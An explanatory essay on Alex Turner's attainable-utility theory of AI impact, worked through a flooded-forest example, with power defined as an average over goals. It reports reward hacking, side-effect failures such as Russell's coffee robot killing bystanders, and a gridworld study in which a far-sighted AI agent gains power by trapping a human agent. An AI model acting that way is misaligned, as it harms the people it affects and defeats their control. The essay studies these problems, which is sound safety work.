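# How the Same Event Affects Different Agents Differently, and What This Means for Defining Harm by AI

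## The flooded forest and the terms needed to discuss it

In research on AI safety, the impact of an event on an agent is the change that the event makes to how well the agent can achieve its goals. An agent is anything that acts toward goals, such as an animal, a person, an organisation or an AI system. Impact can be positive, negative or zero, and one event can have a different impact on each agent it reaches. Researchers became interested in impact because they wanted AI systems to do their jobs without damaging things nobody had told them to protect, and this required a way to work out how much an action matters and to whom.

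If the ocean submerges a forest, survival there becomes harder for deer and easier for fish. This example comes from *Reframing Impact*, an illustrated sequence of posts that the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) began on the forum LessWrong in 2019. In a post published in February 2020, he asks what the flood has done to the prospects of survival in the forest, and answers that it depends on who is asking. He concludes that events have asymmetric impact on agents, depending on the agents' capabilities, goals, vantage point and knowledge.

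The deer and the fish have the same goal here, which is to stay alive, and they face the same water. The difference is that only the fish can breathe in it. So the flood mostly illustrates capabilities, and the rest of the claim needs other cases. Turner's posts contain a plain example for each item on the list:

- Capabilities: hills full of ore are good news for a settler with the right equipment. For a settler without it they are no use until better tools arrive.
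- Goals: a robot on an invented planet cares about nothing except collections of pebbles. One day all the pebbles turn into obsidian blocks. The robot has lost everything it valued, and a human visitor has lost nothing.
- Vantage point: a traffic jam, in the example that Turner (2019), in *Deducing Impact*, gives, is a big deal to the late commuters stuck in it, and hardly anyone else cares.
- Knowledge: in a discussion under *Attainable Utility Theory*, another post in the sequence, Turner describes a maze in which the player can no longer reach the goal. The player feels this as a setback only after working out enough of the maze's rules to see what has happened.

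### Why AI researchers wanted a measure of impact

Designers nearly always leave something out of the objective they give an AI system. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room. The people who give the order also want the robot not to break a vase in its path, scratch the furniture or bump into anyone, but they don't mention any of this. If the objective covers only the box, and the shortest path runs through the vase, the robot will break the vase, because the objective doesn't penalize that. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2021) repeats a grimmer example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent to buy coffee kills everyone in the coffee shop who is in its way.

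The broken vase is a side effect, a change that an AI system causes and that its task did not require. A year before the gridworlds paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and co-authors, illustrated the problem with the example of a cleaning robot that might disturb its surroundings while it cleans. The paper treats negative side effects as one of two broad ways designers end up with a wrong objective. The other is reward hacking, where the robot finds a way to score well without doing the job. The paper says that a designer who asks a system to do a task should often have asked for something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment" (quoted in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*).

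But nobody has a complete list of those constraints. Leike and colleagues think writing them all out would be too laborious and the resulting list would be brittle. They would prefer the system to have a general tendency to avoid side effects, especially those that are hard to reverse.

They also built a small test of the problem in a gridworld, a board of squares on which the agent moves one square at a time. A box stands between the agent and a goal square. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point for every step. If it takes the short route, it pushes the box into a position it can't undo, while a longer route leaves the box where the agent can still push it back. The experimenters keep a second score, hidden from the agent, which subtracts 5 points if the box ends up stuck against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner.

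Two learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, learned to collect the visible points quite well but did badly on the hidden score, in this test and in others like it. The experimenters had expected this, since neither algorithm has any mechanism for dealing with side effects. The age of the algorithms matters little, because the short route earns more visible points and a more capable learner with the same objective would find it sooner.

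One repair is to make the system avoid all side effects, for instance with an impact penalty, a term that designers subtract from the system's reward in proportion to the impact of its action. But Amodei and his co-authors describe avoiding side effects as a stand-in for what people actually care about, which is avoiding negative effects on others. They write, in a line that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues quote, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." This seems right, but it only covers the case in which everybody agrees. It gives no guidance about the flood, which helps the fish but harms the deer. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that a positive effect for one agent may be a negative effect for another.

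Several of the early proposals that Leike and colleagues review compare states of the world and penalise the distance between them. That distance depends heavily on which features of the world one decides to count. Turner thinks the amount of change in the world is the wrong quantity to measure altogether. He asks readers to imagine someone jumbling stars that no one can ever reach, which would be an enormous physical change but make no difference to us. Similarly, the flood puts the same trees under the same water whether one is thinking of deer or fish, so a measure of how much the forest has changed gives a single number for both. To get a separate number for each, one has to measure what each animal can still do.

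### States, actions, rewards and value

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Understanding them requires no mathematics beyond multiplication and averages.

A state describes the whole situation at one moment. In the gridworld, the state is the positions of the agent and the box. For a deer in the forest, it would include where the deer is standing, how deep the water is and what food is left. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as moving one square to the left or running uphill. Each action leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. For example, a deer that jumps for a rock may not land on it.

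After each step the agent receives a number called a reward, and the rule that assigns these numbers represents the agent's goal. We could give a deer whose only goal is survival a point for every day it stays alive, and the robot that hoards pebbles a point for every pebble. Reward here is a way of describing a goal, so it applies to deer even though nobody actually gives them points. It is not a claim about how training works. Turner has since argued that it is a mistake to assume that the reward used in training an AI system becomes the system's goal.

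A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state the agent might be in. A deer's policy might begin, "Graze where the grass is thickest, and if the water rises, head for the ridge."

Discounting is the usual way to make later rewards count for less. It multiplies a reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately, 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. An agent that receives a reward of 10 at each of these times has a discounted total of 27.1. A patient agent has a factor close to 1, and as the factor approaches 0, the agent cares about little beyond the next moment.

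The value of a state under a given policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in that state and follows that policy. "Expect" here means an average weighted by probability, so an even chance of 50 points or nothing is worth 25. The same state can have a high value under a sensible policy and a low one under a foolish policy. An optimal policy makes the value of every state as high as possible, and a state's value under such a policy is its optimal value.

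Researchers often want the corresponding number for a single action, called its Q-value. An episode of the podcast AXRP (2021) with Turner as the guest explains that the Q-value of an action in a state measures how well you can achieve your goal if you take that action there. In the gridworld, if the careful route takes two more steps than the careless one and there is no discounting, the first step of the careful route has a Q-value two points lower than the first step of the careless route. The agent ruins the position of the box only because of this difference.

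### Attainable utility

Turner's own term is attainable utility, which is how well an agent can expect to achieve a given goal from its current situation if it acts as well as it can. In the vocabulary above, it is the optimal value of the agent's current state when the rewards represent that goal. An event's impact on the agent is then the change it causes in the agent's attainable utility.

Each attainable utility belongs to a particular goal, so any agent has many of them at once. Turner gives the example of someone choosing a place for a settlement. Fertile soil means a high attainable utility for growing food, and a clean river nearby means a high one for having water to drink. Cultivating the soil raises the first, and polluting the river lowers the second. A person suddenly stranded on the moon without equipment would have a very low attainable utility for almost any goal, though Turner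 allows that it might be high for dying as quickly as possible.

Attainable utility assumes the agent acts as well as it can, so it depends on the best plan open to the agent, whatever the agent actually does. If a deer could reach the ridge but panics and stands still, its attainable utility was higher than its fate suggests. Turner adds that attainable utility is calculated from the agent's beliefs, which may be false. By this measure, a deer asleep at the far end of the forest has lost no attainable utility until it wakes and sees the water, although a person watching from the ridge would already rate its chances as poor.

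Turner has proved that, in one simplified setting, describing events this way doesn't throw away facts about the world. The setting is an environment with finitely many states and actions and no element of chance. Anyone who knows the attainable utility of every possible goal from every state can reconstruct a map of which states lead to which, and anyone who has the map can work out the utilities, apart from labels and duplicate actions.

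Readers of *Attainable Utility Theory* asked Turner whether people mean a change in ability when they talk about impact. One gave the example of a taxi driver who learns where his customer wants to go, arguing that the address must have an impact on the driver because it determines everything he does for the next half hour. Turner replied that a driver who doesn't mind where he goes can get what he wants just as well after hearing the address as before. Turner counts only changes in this ability as impact, but he accepted that one could also study how much an event changes somebody's plans.

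Another reader imagined a distant planet that blew up long ago. No one could have influenced it, and by the reader's morality the joy and suffering on it cancelled out exactly. The news of its destruction still felt like a big deal to the reader, but to Turner it would feel like learning a fact.

That disagreement seems hard to settle. Turner's evidence is introspection and thought experiments, and he tried the early posts on only about twenty people, who shared his intuitions. He grants that other minds may work differently. He even agrees that his central claim, that things matter to us when they change our ability to get what we want, is a tautology, but he says almost everyone who had written about impact before him had overlooked it and started with examples about vases. The psychology may not matter much for designing AI systems. If people want an AI system to leave them able to pursue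 their goals, a measure of that ability is useful whether or not it matches all their feelings about exploding planets.

Now suppose an AI system that controls a sea barrier caused the flood. It let the ocean into the forest because that was the most efficient way to meet its objective, which includes neither deer nor fish. For the goal of survival, the deer's attainable utility has collapsed and the fish's has gone up. Did the system do harm, and if so, to whom?

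## How the impact of an event on one agent is calculated

Nobody can say whom the flood harmed without a figure for each animal's prospects with the water and another for its prospects without it. Attainable utility supplies those figures. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, it looks like this:

AU = max over π of E [ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + γ³R(s₃) + … ]

The state the agent is in now is s₀, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states it passes through later. R is the reward that the agent's goal attaches to a state, γ (gamma) is the discount factor, and π (pi) stands for a policy. E is the average over everything that might happen under that policy, weighted by how likely the agent believes each outcome to be. To find AU, one works out this average for every policy open to the agent and keeps the highest. Impact is then a subtraction:

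impact = AU after the event − AU before the event

The formula includes all four items on Turner's list. The agent's goals are in R. Its capabilities determine which policies it can choose from and where each one leads, so a deer that can't swim has no policy that gets it across deep water. Its vantage point is s₀, the place and moment from which it starts, and the probabilities in E come from its knowledge. The discount factor isn't on the list, but one can treat the impatience it represents as part of the agent's goals.

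It is unclear what R should stand for in a person. When a reader of *Attainable Utility Theory* asked Turner which sense of "want" he meant, he said he hadn't thought about it at length. On introspection, never being able to like anything again seemed terrible to him, but not as bad as possible, because he also has preferences about the world beyond his own enjoyment. Losing the capacity to want things seemed more like losing much of his ability to carry out plans, since good things might still happen but he would no longer be steering towards them.

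Another reader, Slider, was confused about how attainable utility relates to ordinary expected utility, and correctly suspected that the two must be close for an agent that expects to maximise. Attainable utility is the expected utility of the agent's best policy, so the two differ only for an agent that could do well but won't, like the deer that panics and stands still.

The formula subtracts the agent's earlier attainable utility because a state of affairs has no impact by itself. Turner imagines people who grew up expecting the sun to go supernova. Discovering that it won't would be a very big deal to them, but the same fact has no impact on us because we always expected the sun to keep shining. Slider wasn't convinced, so Turner asked whether it wouldn't feel like a big deal to learn that you and your family won't die in a week. Slider answered that members of a doomsday cult who live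 through the appointed date don't celebrate but wonder what to do now. By the formula, the cultists' attainable utility rose sharply when they learned they would live, however they felt about it. What should count as "before" is a question about baselines, which belongs with the discussion of vantage point.

### A flood in numbers

The following flood is an invented illustration, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

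- There is a river, a valley beside it and a hill above the valley. The flood fills the valley and never drains.
- A deer gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the dry valley, 0.6 on the hill and 0 in water.
- A fish gets 0.5 per step in the river and 1 in the flooded valley. It can't use the dry valley or the hill.
- At each step an agent collects the reward for the place where it is, and then it may move. A move takes one step.
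- The discount factor is 0.9.

A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, so a reward of 0.6 at every step forever is worth 6, and a reward of 0.5 is worth 5. If the rewards begin one step later, we multiply their total value by 0.9.

Before the flood, the best the fish can do is stay in the river, which is worth 5. After the water rises, the fish collects 0.5 where it is and then swims into the valley, where a future worth 10 begins one step later. That delay reduces the 10 to 9, so the total is 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, a gain of 4.5.

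Before the flood, a deer grazing in the valley has a future worth 10. If it can swim, its best plan after the flood is to swim to the hill. It gets nothing for the step it spends in the water. Its future on the hill would be worth 6, but starting one step late reduces that to 5.4. If the deer can't swim, its future after the flood is worth 0.

| Agent | AU before | AU after | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
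| Fish in the river | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5 | +4.5 |
| Deer in the valley, can swim | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | −4.6 |
| Deer in the valley, can't swim | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Deer already on the hill | 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | −3.6 |
| Deer in the valley, can swim, values only being on the hill (1 per step there, 0 elsewhere) | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 |

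Comparing two deer is more useful than comparing a deer with a fish, because a deer and a fish differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the difference in impact. The two ordinary deer in the valley differ only in whether they can swim, and this ability adds 5.4 to a deer's attainable utility after the flood. The impact also depends on how well a deer swims. If a poor swimmer reaches the hill half the time and otherwise drowns, its attainable utility after the flood is half of 5.4, or 2.7, and the impact is −7.3.

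The flood does not reach the deer on the hill, but that deer still loses 3.6 because its best plan before the flood was to walk down to better grazing. The deer in the last row has the same body as the first swimmer, stands in the same place and meets the same water. It loses nothing because it only wants to be on the hill, which is one step away with or without the flood.

Knowing about the flood makes a difference one step earlier, when the valley is still dry but the water is about to arrive. A deer that doesn't know stays where it is, collects 1, and is then caught in the flood. A deer that has been warned also collects 1 but leaves at once, so it is on the hill when the water comes.

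| Deer in the valley, one step before the flood | No warning | Warning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can swim | 1 + 0.9 × 5.4 = 5.86 | 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 | 0.54 |
| Can't swim | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 | 5.4 |

The warning is worth ten times as much to the deer that can't swim if the calculation is done by an onlooker who knows that the water is coming and that the unwarned deer will stay. The unwarned deer, going by its own beliefs, would put its attainable utility at 10, and from its point of view the warning lowers that to 6.4. If we instead combine the true facts with the best policy the deer could physically follow, we get 6.4 with or without the warning, since only ignorance stops it from leaving. So before saying how a piece of information affected an agent, one has to settle whose beliefs go into E and whether the agent will actually find its best policy.

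The results also depend on how patient the deer is. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth only 2, and the prospects of the swimmer in the valley fall from 2 to 0.6. This is a loss of 70%, compared with 46% for the more patient deer. Both deer are the same distance from the hill, but the single step in the water makes up a larger share of the impatient deer's future.

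Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports an unpublished result by Jacob Stavrianos that multiplying all the rewards by a positive number multiplies every attainable utility by the same number. If we had doubled the deer's rewards, to 2 for a step in the dry valley and 1.2 for a step on the hill, the swimmer's loss would be 9.2 instead of 4.6, but its situation would be the same. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the loss, because it raises the figures before and after the flood by the same amount. We can therefore compare a deer's losses with one another, but nothing so far allows us to add the fish's +4.5 to the swimmer's −4.6 and call the flood roughly neutral.

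### Is impact a change in the state of the world?

The five rows of the first table all describe the same water in the same valley, so measures of how much the world has changed give the same result for each. Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), argued in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that such measures are based on the mistaken assumption that impact is primarily about how the state of the world changes.

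His case against it rests on thought experiments, including one about jumbled stars that no one can ever reach. Kaj Sotala, a reader of the post, gave a more everyday version. A stack of money fifty steps in front of you is much the same as one fifty steps behind you, because you can walk to either. Moving the money from the moon to Alpha Centauri would be an enormous displacement, but you can't spend it in either place.

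Another reader, Ricardo Meneghin, asked how anyone knows that jumbling the stars is a huge change. With unlimited computing power, one could compare two complete descriptions of the universe, but agents rely on an internal picture of the world instead. In a useful picture, the air molecules an agent pushes aside as it walks don't matter, while people may matter a great deal. Meneghin thinks the distance between two states in such a picture would be a good measure of impact, and that we would get it without extra work.

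This is the best defence of the state-based view in the discussion, but it needs a source for the weights. A deer's picture of the valley would give weight to the grass, and a fish's to the depth of the water, because of what each is trying to do. Once the weights depend on an agent's goals, the measure is close to attainable utility. In the post, Turner describes a measure of reachable states weighted by how much we care about them as his own theory with extra steps. A distance also has no sign. The flood might be a large change in both the deer's picture and the fish's, and we could not tell from the distances which of them was better off.

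Turner's other argument is a dilemma about ontology, our ideas of what the world is made of. If our sense of impact followed the details of the world's state, it would either depend on our ontology or not. Turner compares two cases in which you receive a $20,000 bonus. In the first, you have no idea what anything is made of but can still go about your day. In the second, you have your usual understanding of the world. Turner predicts that the bonus will feel just as big in both cases, which suggests that our sense of impact doesn't depend on our ontology.

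But Turner thinks an ontological crisis can disrupt our sense of impact, which shouldn't happen in that case. In such a crisis, a person might learn that everything consists of particles and conclude that love can't exist. Turner had one about two years before writing the post. He remembers being unsure what was a big deal, and his sense of impact returned to normal when the crisis ended. During the crisis, he no longer knew what to use for R in the formula, so he had nothing to maximise.

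The bonus is fairly convincing. The crisis is much weaker evidence, since it is one person's memory of a bad time, and a defender of the state-based view could say that someone in that condition judges impact poorly. Sotala doubts that most such crises affect our basic values, which he thinks are things like feeling loved, safe and competent. He thinks we build our concepts to help us get these things. His example is American law, which used to give landowners control of everything above their land, with no fixed limit. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. On Sotala's reading, people revised the concept of owning land by consulting values they already had. If he is right, someone in a crisis still has an R but has lost track of which actions serve it. Attainable utility becomes uncertain either way, so Turner's conclusion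 holds even if Sotala is right.

A commenter, jollybard, objected more bluntly that "cat" and "vase" don't become meaningless when people change their ontology. People translate them into the new terms, so the state of the world remains well defined. Turner replied that this translation was a big part of his point. jollybard ended by suggesting that impact isn't very important unless it is defined as a change in utility, which is close to what Turner had proposed.

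The state of the world still matters. Turner grants that something has to be physically different for an event to feel impactful, but denies that every physical difference counts. He compares this to a calculator, where the state of the circuits determines what is displayed even though the sum isn't about circuits.

Another commenter, johnswentworth, raised the problem that a utility function applies to things in an agent's model of the world, and some of those things may not exist. Someone who believes in ghosts may care whether the ghosts are happy. If this person can do things that make the ghosts seem happier, their attainable utility is high according to their own beliefs, even though no ghost is actually happier. If we use the true facts instead, as the onlooker did for the unwarned deer, it isn't clear what a ghost's true happiness would be. Turner agreed that the formalism wasn't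 quite right for use as an AI system's explicit objective.

The commenter riceissa pointed out that state-based measures seem easier to calculate, whereas an AI system would need a detailed understanding of human values to know its impact on people in Turner's sense. Turner answered that his theory describes why people find things impactful, and that what to build is a separate question. This seems fair, but it makes the theory less useful to engineers than it first appears. DanielFilan would have preferred to start with situations in which an AI system might do too much, and then look for what they have in common. Turner said that his order was mostly a matter of exposition. He also worried that people who start from test cases mix up several different things they want from a safe system.

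### What the formula leaves out

Turner argued that earlier writers had missed the tautology at the centre of his theory. His example was a blog post on relative reachability, a method that penalises an AI system for making states of the world harder to reach. He noted that the post's opening paragraph was about disruption to the agent's environment, not anyone's ability to do things.

Unlike the tautology, the formula makes assumptions that could be wrong. It assumes that a single number can capture an agent's prospects, that the agent's best policy is the right one to consider, and that a constant discount factor describes how the agent feels about delay. The example of the taxi driver who learns his customer's address casts doubt on the first assumption. Slider would have agreed that impact concerns *how* we can get what we want, but Turner's version concerns how *well* we can get it,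 and one address isn't better or worse than another.

The deer that values only the hill is in the same position as the driver. Before the flood it would have walked there, and now it has to swim, but the impact on it is zero. Turner is entitled to define impact this way, but the definition has an odd result when applied to people. If an AI system made everybody in a town give up their way of life for another that suited their goals exactly as well, the measured impact on each of them would be zero, and I doubt many of the residents would describe it that way.

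The reader who proposed the example of the distant planet, whose joy and suffering cancel out, thought that the feeling of impact is a proxy for changes in how well our values are satisfied. He thought a contrived case could trigger the feeling even when nothing of value has changed. He suggested that people may actually be responding to how valuable a piece of information seems. Turner asked him to say more about where the proxy fails.

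Turner says the news has no impact, and the formula gives the same result because the loss of the planet adds zero to the value of every policy. If the planet had contained more joy than suffering, its loss would lower the value of every policy by the same amount for someone who cares about that joy. Their attainable utility would fall, so the formula would give a negative impact, even though they could still do everything they could do before. Similarly, a deer that cared about a herd on an island it could never visit would lose attainable utility if the herd drowned. "Ability to get what we want" is therefore a slightly misleading description of attainable utility, which also covers things we want but cannot influence.

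### What attainable utilities reveal about the environment

Even if impact isn't primarily about the state of the world, attainable utilities can still describe the world's structure. Turner's theorem, mentioned earlier, shows that in finite environments with no element of chance, they are enough to work out which states lead to which. Anyone who knows this can also easily calculate the attainable utilities, by finding the best route for each goal and adding up the rewards along it.

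To construct the map, the proof takes each state in turn and uses a goal that gives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. If the attainable utility from that state is more than 1, the agent must be able to stay there or come back. Any other state from which the agent can reach that state in one step has an attainable utility equal to the highest value for that goal multiplied by the discount factor. The proof therefore needs only as many goals as there are states.

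The deer that values only the hill has a goal of this kind. With a discount factor of 0.9, the hill is worth 10 to it and the valley 9, so the valley must be one step from the hill. The flooded valley is still worth 9 to a deer that can swim, so its route to the hill is open, but it is worth 0 to a deer with the same goal that can't swim, so that deer's route is gone. Someone who had never seen the forest could tell from these values which deer the flood had cut off.

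This calculation requires the goals as well as the utilities. In an example from Turner, the discount factor is 0.5 and a state has an attainable utility of 1.5. The state could give a reward of 1 and lead to a state with a utility of 1, or give a reward of 0.8 and lead to a state with a utility of 1.4. Both add up to 1.5 after discounting, so we can't tell where the state leads without knowing the reward.

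The theorem also fails when actions can have random outcomes, as they often do in real environments. Suppose a deer can walk to a hill or a ridge, or take a slippery path that leads to one of them at random. The slippery path is never better than walking to whichever place the deer prefers, so the deer's attainable utility for every goal is the same with or without the path. The path's existence and its odds can't be inferred from a list of attainable utilities.

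Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't prove that impact is about attainable utility rather than the state of the world. Two descriptions containing the same information is not in itself a reason to prefer one of them. The equivalence also requires the attainable utilities for a whole range of goals, while the impact on an actual agent involves only the goals it has. The one figure that matters to the hill-loving swimmer is 9 both before and after the flood, so nobody could tell from it that there had been a flood.

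A zero like this is very rare among all the goals an agent might have. Turner proves in the same dissertation that if we pick the reward for each state at random from a continuous range, the probability that two given states have the same attainable utility is zero. The flood has no impact on the hill-loving deer only because the deer's goal gives exactly the same reward to the dry valley as to the flooded one, and the same reward to the hill in either case. An agent with a randomly picked goal would even gain or lose a little when someone rearranged unreachable stars, because its goal would give the two arrangements slightly different rewards. Such a change doesn't affect us because human goals happen not to depend on how those stars are arranged.

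## Goals: events that matter to some agents and events that matter to nearly all

An agent with different goals from ours might care about those stars. Turner divides an event's impact on an agent into a part that depends on the agent's particular goals and a part that would affect almost any agent in its place. He introduces the division with three hypothetical disasters.

In the first disaster, all the pebbles of XYZ, a robot Pebblehoarder on the planet Pebblia, turn to obsidian. Turner compares XYZ's despair to what we might feel if the Earth had shattered. In the second, we learn that humans are being tortured on a distant planet called Iniron. We want to help them, but XYZ doesn't care, because no pebbles are at stake.

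The third disaster Turner considers is an asteroid hitting the Earth. If a human and XYZ are on Earth, this is a disaster for both, because XYZ can't hoard pebbles once it is destroyed. If they are on Pebblia, the human still grieves, but XYZ carries on as before.

The obsidian and the torture have value impact, meaning they matter only to agents with particular goals. The asteroid has objective impact on everyone near it, because nearly any agent in the same position would be worse off, whatever its goals. "Objective" here means independent of goals. An event can have objective impact on some agents without affecting everyone, which is why XYZ, on Pebblia, is calm about the asteroid.

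Most events have both kinds of impact. In one of Turner's examples, Mary gets a raise and hears from Bob that he likes her. She can use the money for almost anything, so the raise is mostly objective impact, while Bob's news is good only because of how she feels about him. A reader of the post described getting into a PhD programme at Berkeley. The stipend would have helped nearly anyone, but he valued the place for the chance to learn about AI alignment and live near his friends. He compared these benefits to a $100 gift voucher that is non-transferable and works in only one shop.

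### How many agents count as nearly all?

Another reader doubted that the distinction was robust, since Turner gave no test for telling the two kinds of impact apart, for example when an event matters to half of all agents, or to a tenth. Turner declined to draw an exact line. He expects any natural event to affect either a very low percentage of agents or a very high one, and he thinks the exceptions would be contrived, such as a device that shuts down every agent whose goal, written out in code, starts with a 0.

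The voucher suggests that more events fall in the middle than this, because the contents of a shop are useful for many goals but not for many others. Counting every agent that an event affects won't work either, because even rearranging the stars makes a tiny difference to almost every randomly picked goal. A useful count must include only the goals that an event sets back, perhaps by more than some minimum amount.

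That count depends on the distribution of goals, meaning which goals we include and how much weight each one gets. The invented flood from the last section shows how much difference this makes. Suppose we don't know what a deer in the valley wants, so we choose its rewards for the dry valley, the hill and the water independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the deer can't swim, it drowns and stays in the water forever. Mathematically, being dead is just another state, so the deer keeps receiving its reward for being in the water.

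With the same discount factor of 0.9, drowning sets back 65% of these random goals and advances the other 35%. If the deer had a hundred dry places within one step instead of two, drowning would set back 94%, because the best of a hundred places usually has a higher reward than being dead. If we only allow goals that give no reward for being dead, drowning sets back 100% of them. For a deer that can swim, the water replaces the dry valley as one of its two places, so the flood sets back exactly half of the random goals.

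Turner explicitly excludes agents that think every outcome equally good. They wouldn't mind the asteroid, but he calls them contrived, points out that they wouldn't do much, and says they are very rare under any reasonable distribution. This is plausible, but it depends on which distributions count as reasonable, as a long exchange with a reader called Ofer showed. Ofer considered environments that branch like a regular tree, where every state leads to the same number of new states and none ever recurs. A conversation with a chatbot is like this if we treat the whole transcript so far as the state. If we pick the reward for each state independently, an agent's average prospects are the same everywhere in the tree, so no event inside it could be good or bad for agents in general.

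Turner accepted this and saw no problem in it. The way we describe states determines which goals we can express, and he thinks the theory should reflect that. But it means that an "objective" impact is always relative to a description of the world and a set of goals, even though it doesn't depend on any one agent's goal.

### Power as an average over goals

Our abilities to do different things often rise and fall together. On AXRP, Turner gave the examples that dying stops you from achieving either of two goals, while becoming faster probably helps with both. When he first used randomly generated goals to restrain an AI system, in 2019, he had no formal explanation for this pattern, and he began studying power to find one.

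Power is an agent's average attainable utility over many possible goals. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the exact definition that Turner and his co-authors settled on:

power in state s = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [ AU(s) − R(s) ]

For each goal, we take the attainable utility from the current state and subtract the reward for that state, since an agent shouldn't get credit for where it already is. We then average over the goals, weighting each by its probability. The fraction in front converts the total into something like a reward per step. Without it, power would grow without limit as the discount factor γ approached 1. A related measure called empowerment doesn't require goals, and measures how strongly an agent's actions determine its future states.

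Before the flood, the deer in the valley can spend its future there or on the hill. For random goals of the kind used above, the better of two places is worth 2/3 per step on average, so the deer's power is 0.67. If it drowns, it has only one place, worth 1/2 on average. The fish starts with only the river and gains the flooded valley.

| Agent | Power before the flood | Power after |
|---|---|---|
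| Fish in the river | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Deer in the valley, can swim | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Deer in the valley, can't swim | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The swimmer lost 4.6 in attainable utility for its actual goal but lost no power. By this measure its whole loss is value impact, because it comes from preferring grass to water. Most people would say that a deer treading water has lost some power too. Its measured power doesn't fall because the random goals are as likely to favour treading water as grazing. A distribution closer to the goals of real animals would give a different result.

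A reader of some later experiments on power questioned averaging over goals. He imagined Fred, who wants to buy a used car. Fred and the seller would each accept any price between $5,000 and $10,000, so Fred publicly binds himself to pay no more than $5,000 and gets the car at that price. Fred seems to have gained power by giving up options. The definition can account for this if the environment includes the seller's response, because it measures what Fred can attain, not how many options he has, and the money he saves is useful for most goals. The reader's other example is harder to answer. A superhuman machine that could only make paperclips would have little power when averaged over goals, yet everyone would call it powerful.

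### Why one change can help one goal and hurt another

Power is an average of attainable utilities, so it can stay the same when some of them rise and others fall. Suppose a landslide carries a deer from the dry valley to the hill without hurting it, and the deer can walk back in one step. Its attainable utility falls from 10 to 9 if its goal is to be in the valley, and rises from 9 to 10 if its goal is to be on the hill. The deer's body and knowledge are unchanged, and its power is still 0.67.

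This is an opportunity cost, where getting closer to one thing takes an agent further from another. Turner proved that, in finite deterministic environments, opportunity cost exists if and only if some state has more than one possible future. A possible future is the path an agent would take under some policy, described by how often it visits each state, with later visits counting less.

One direction is easy, since an agent with only one possible future never has a choice that could reduce its attainable utility. For the other direction, suppose an agent can move from some state to either of two different states, A and B, and its goal rewards only A. From B, it needs at least one more step to reach A, so its attainable utility in B is at most γ times what it is in A. The agent therefore loses attainable utility by going to B instead of A. This is true even if every state is one step from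 every other, because the agent can't be in both A and B on the next step.

The proof requires γ to be less than 1. An agent that cared about the distant future as much as the present wouldn't mind the extra step, provided it could always get back. For any less patient agent with real choices, some changes will favour one of its possible goals over another. A measure of impact based on a single goal will therefore miss some losses, and an average over goals may cancel them out.

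### Two agents on one board

In the flood, the fish gained power and the deer that can't swim lost it, though neither wanted anything from the other. Researchers suspected that such conflict would be common among capable agents. But Jacob Stavrianos, describing a project that Turner supervised, writes that it wasn't clear how to formalise the intuition that most such agents would fight over resources.

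Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, tried to measure the power of two agents on a small board, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI system. A state is a pair of positions, and each agent's goal is a set of rewards, one for every state, picked at random between 0 and 1. The human agent first learned the best policy for its goal while the AI agent moved at random. The experimenters then froze the human agent's policy and let the AI agent learn the best response to it. They repeated this for many pairs of goals and averaged the results to estimate each agent's power in every state.

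The experimenters first used a board of nine squares. When the two agents always had the same goal, their powers were identical in every state. The human agent had slightly more power with the AI agent in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), because the AI agent would use the better position for their shared goal. When the goals were unrelated, the correlation between the agents' powers was about −0.5, so states that gave one agent more power tended to give the other less. When the experimenters mixed the two cases, the correlation between the agents' goals had to reach about 0.2 before the correlation between their powers rose to zero.

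They then moved to a maze of 31 squares, keeping the goals unrelated. They varied how far ahead the agents looked, and whether both could stand on the same square. The correlations between the agents' powers were:

| Discount factor | Agents can share a square | Agents can't share a square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four are negative, but the rule against sharing a square made the conflict milder between short-sighted agents and worse between far-sighted ones. Short-sighted agents get in each other's way when they stand side by side, so they share an interest in staying apart, where both have more power. A far-sighted AI agent can use the rule to trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. The AI agent had the most power in the states where it could move to do this, and the human agent had little power there. The experimenters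 were surprised by how abruptly this effect appeared as they raised the discount factor above about 0.9.

These results show that unrelated goals can be enough to produce conflict, but the design makes conflict more likely in two ways. First, each agent's rewards depend on where both agents are, so whenever the AI agent moves, the human agent faces a completely new set of rewards. Second, the human agent keeps the policy it learned while the AI agent could only wander, so its "power" in these experiments is what it gets from an outdated plan. A human who could adapt would do at least as well against the same AI behaviour, and probably better.

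Harris and simonsdsuo chose this set-up to represent an AI system that learns so fast that humans seem to stand still. They say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, and they would welcome evidence that the conflict is less robust than they think. Harris later released the code as POWERplay so that others could run their own experiments.

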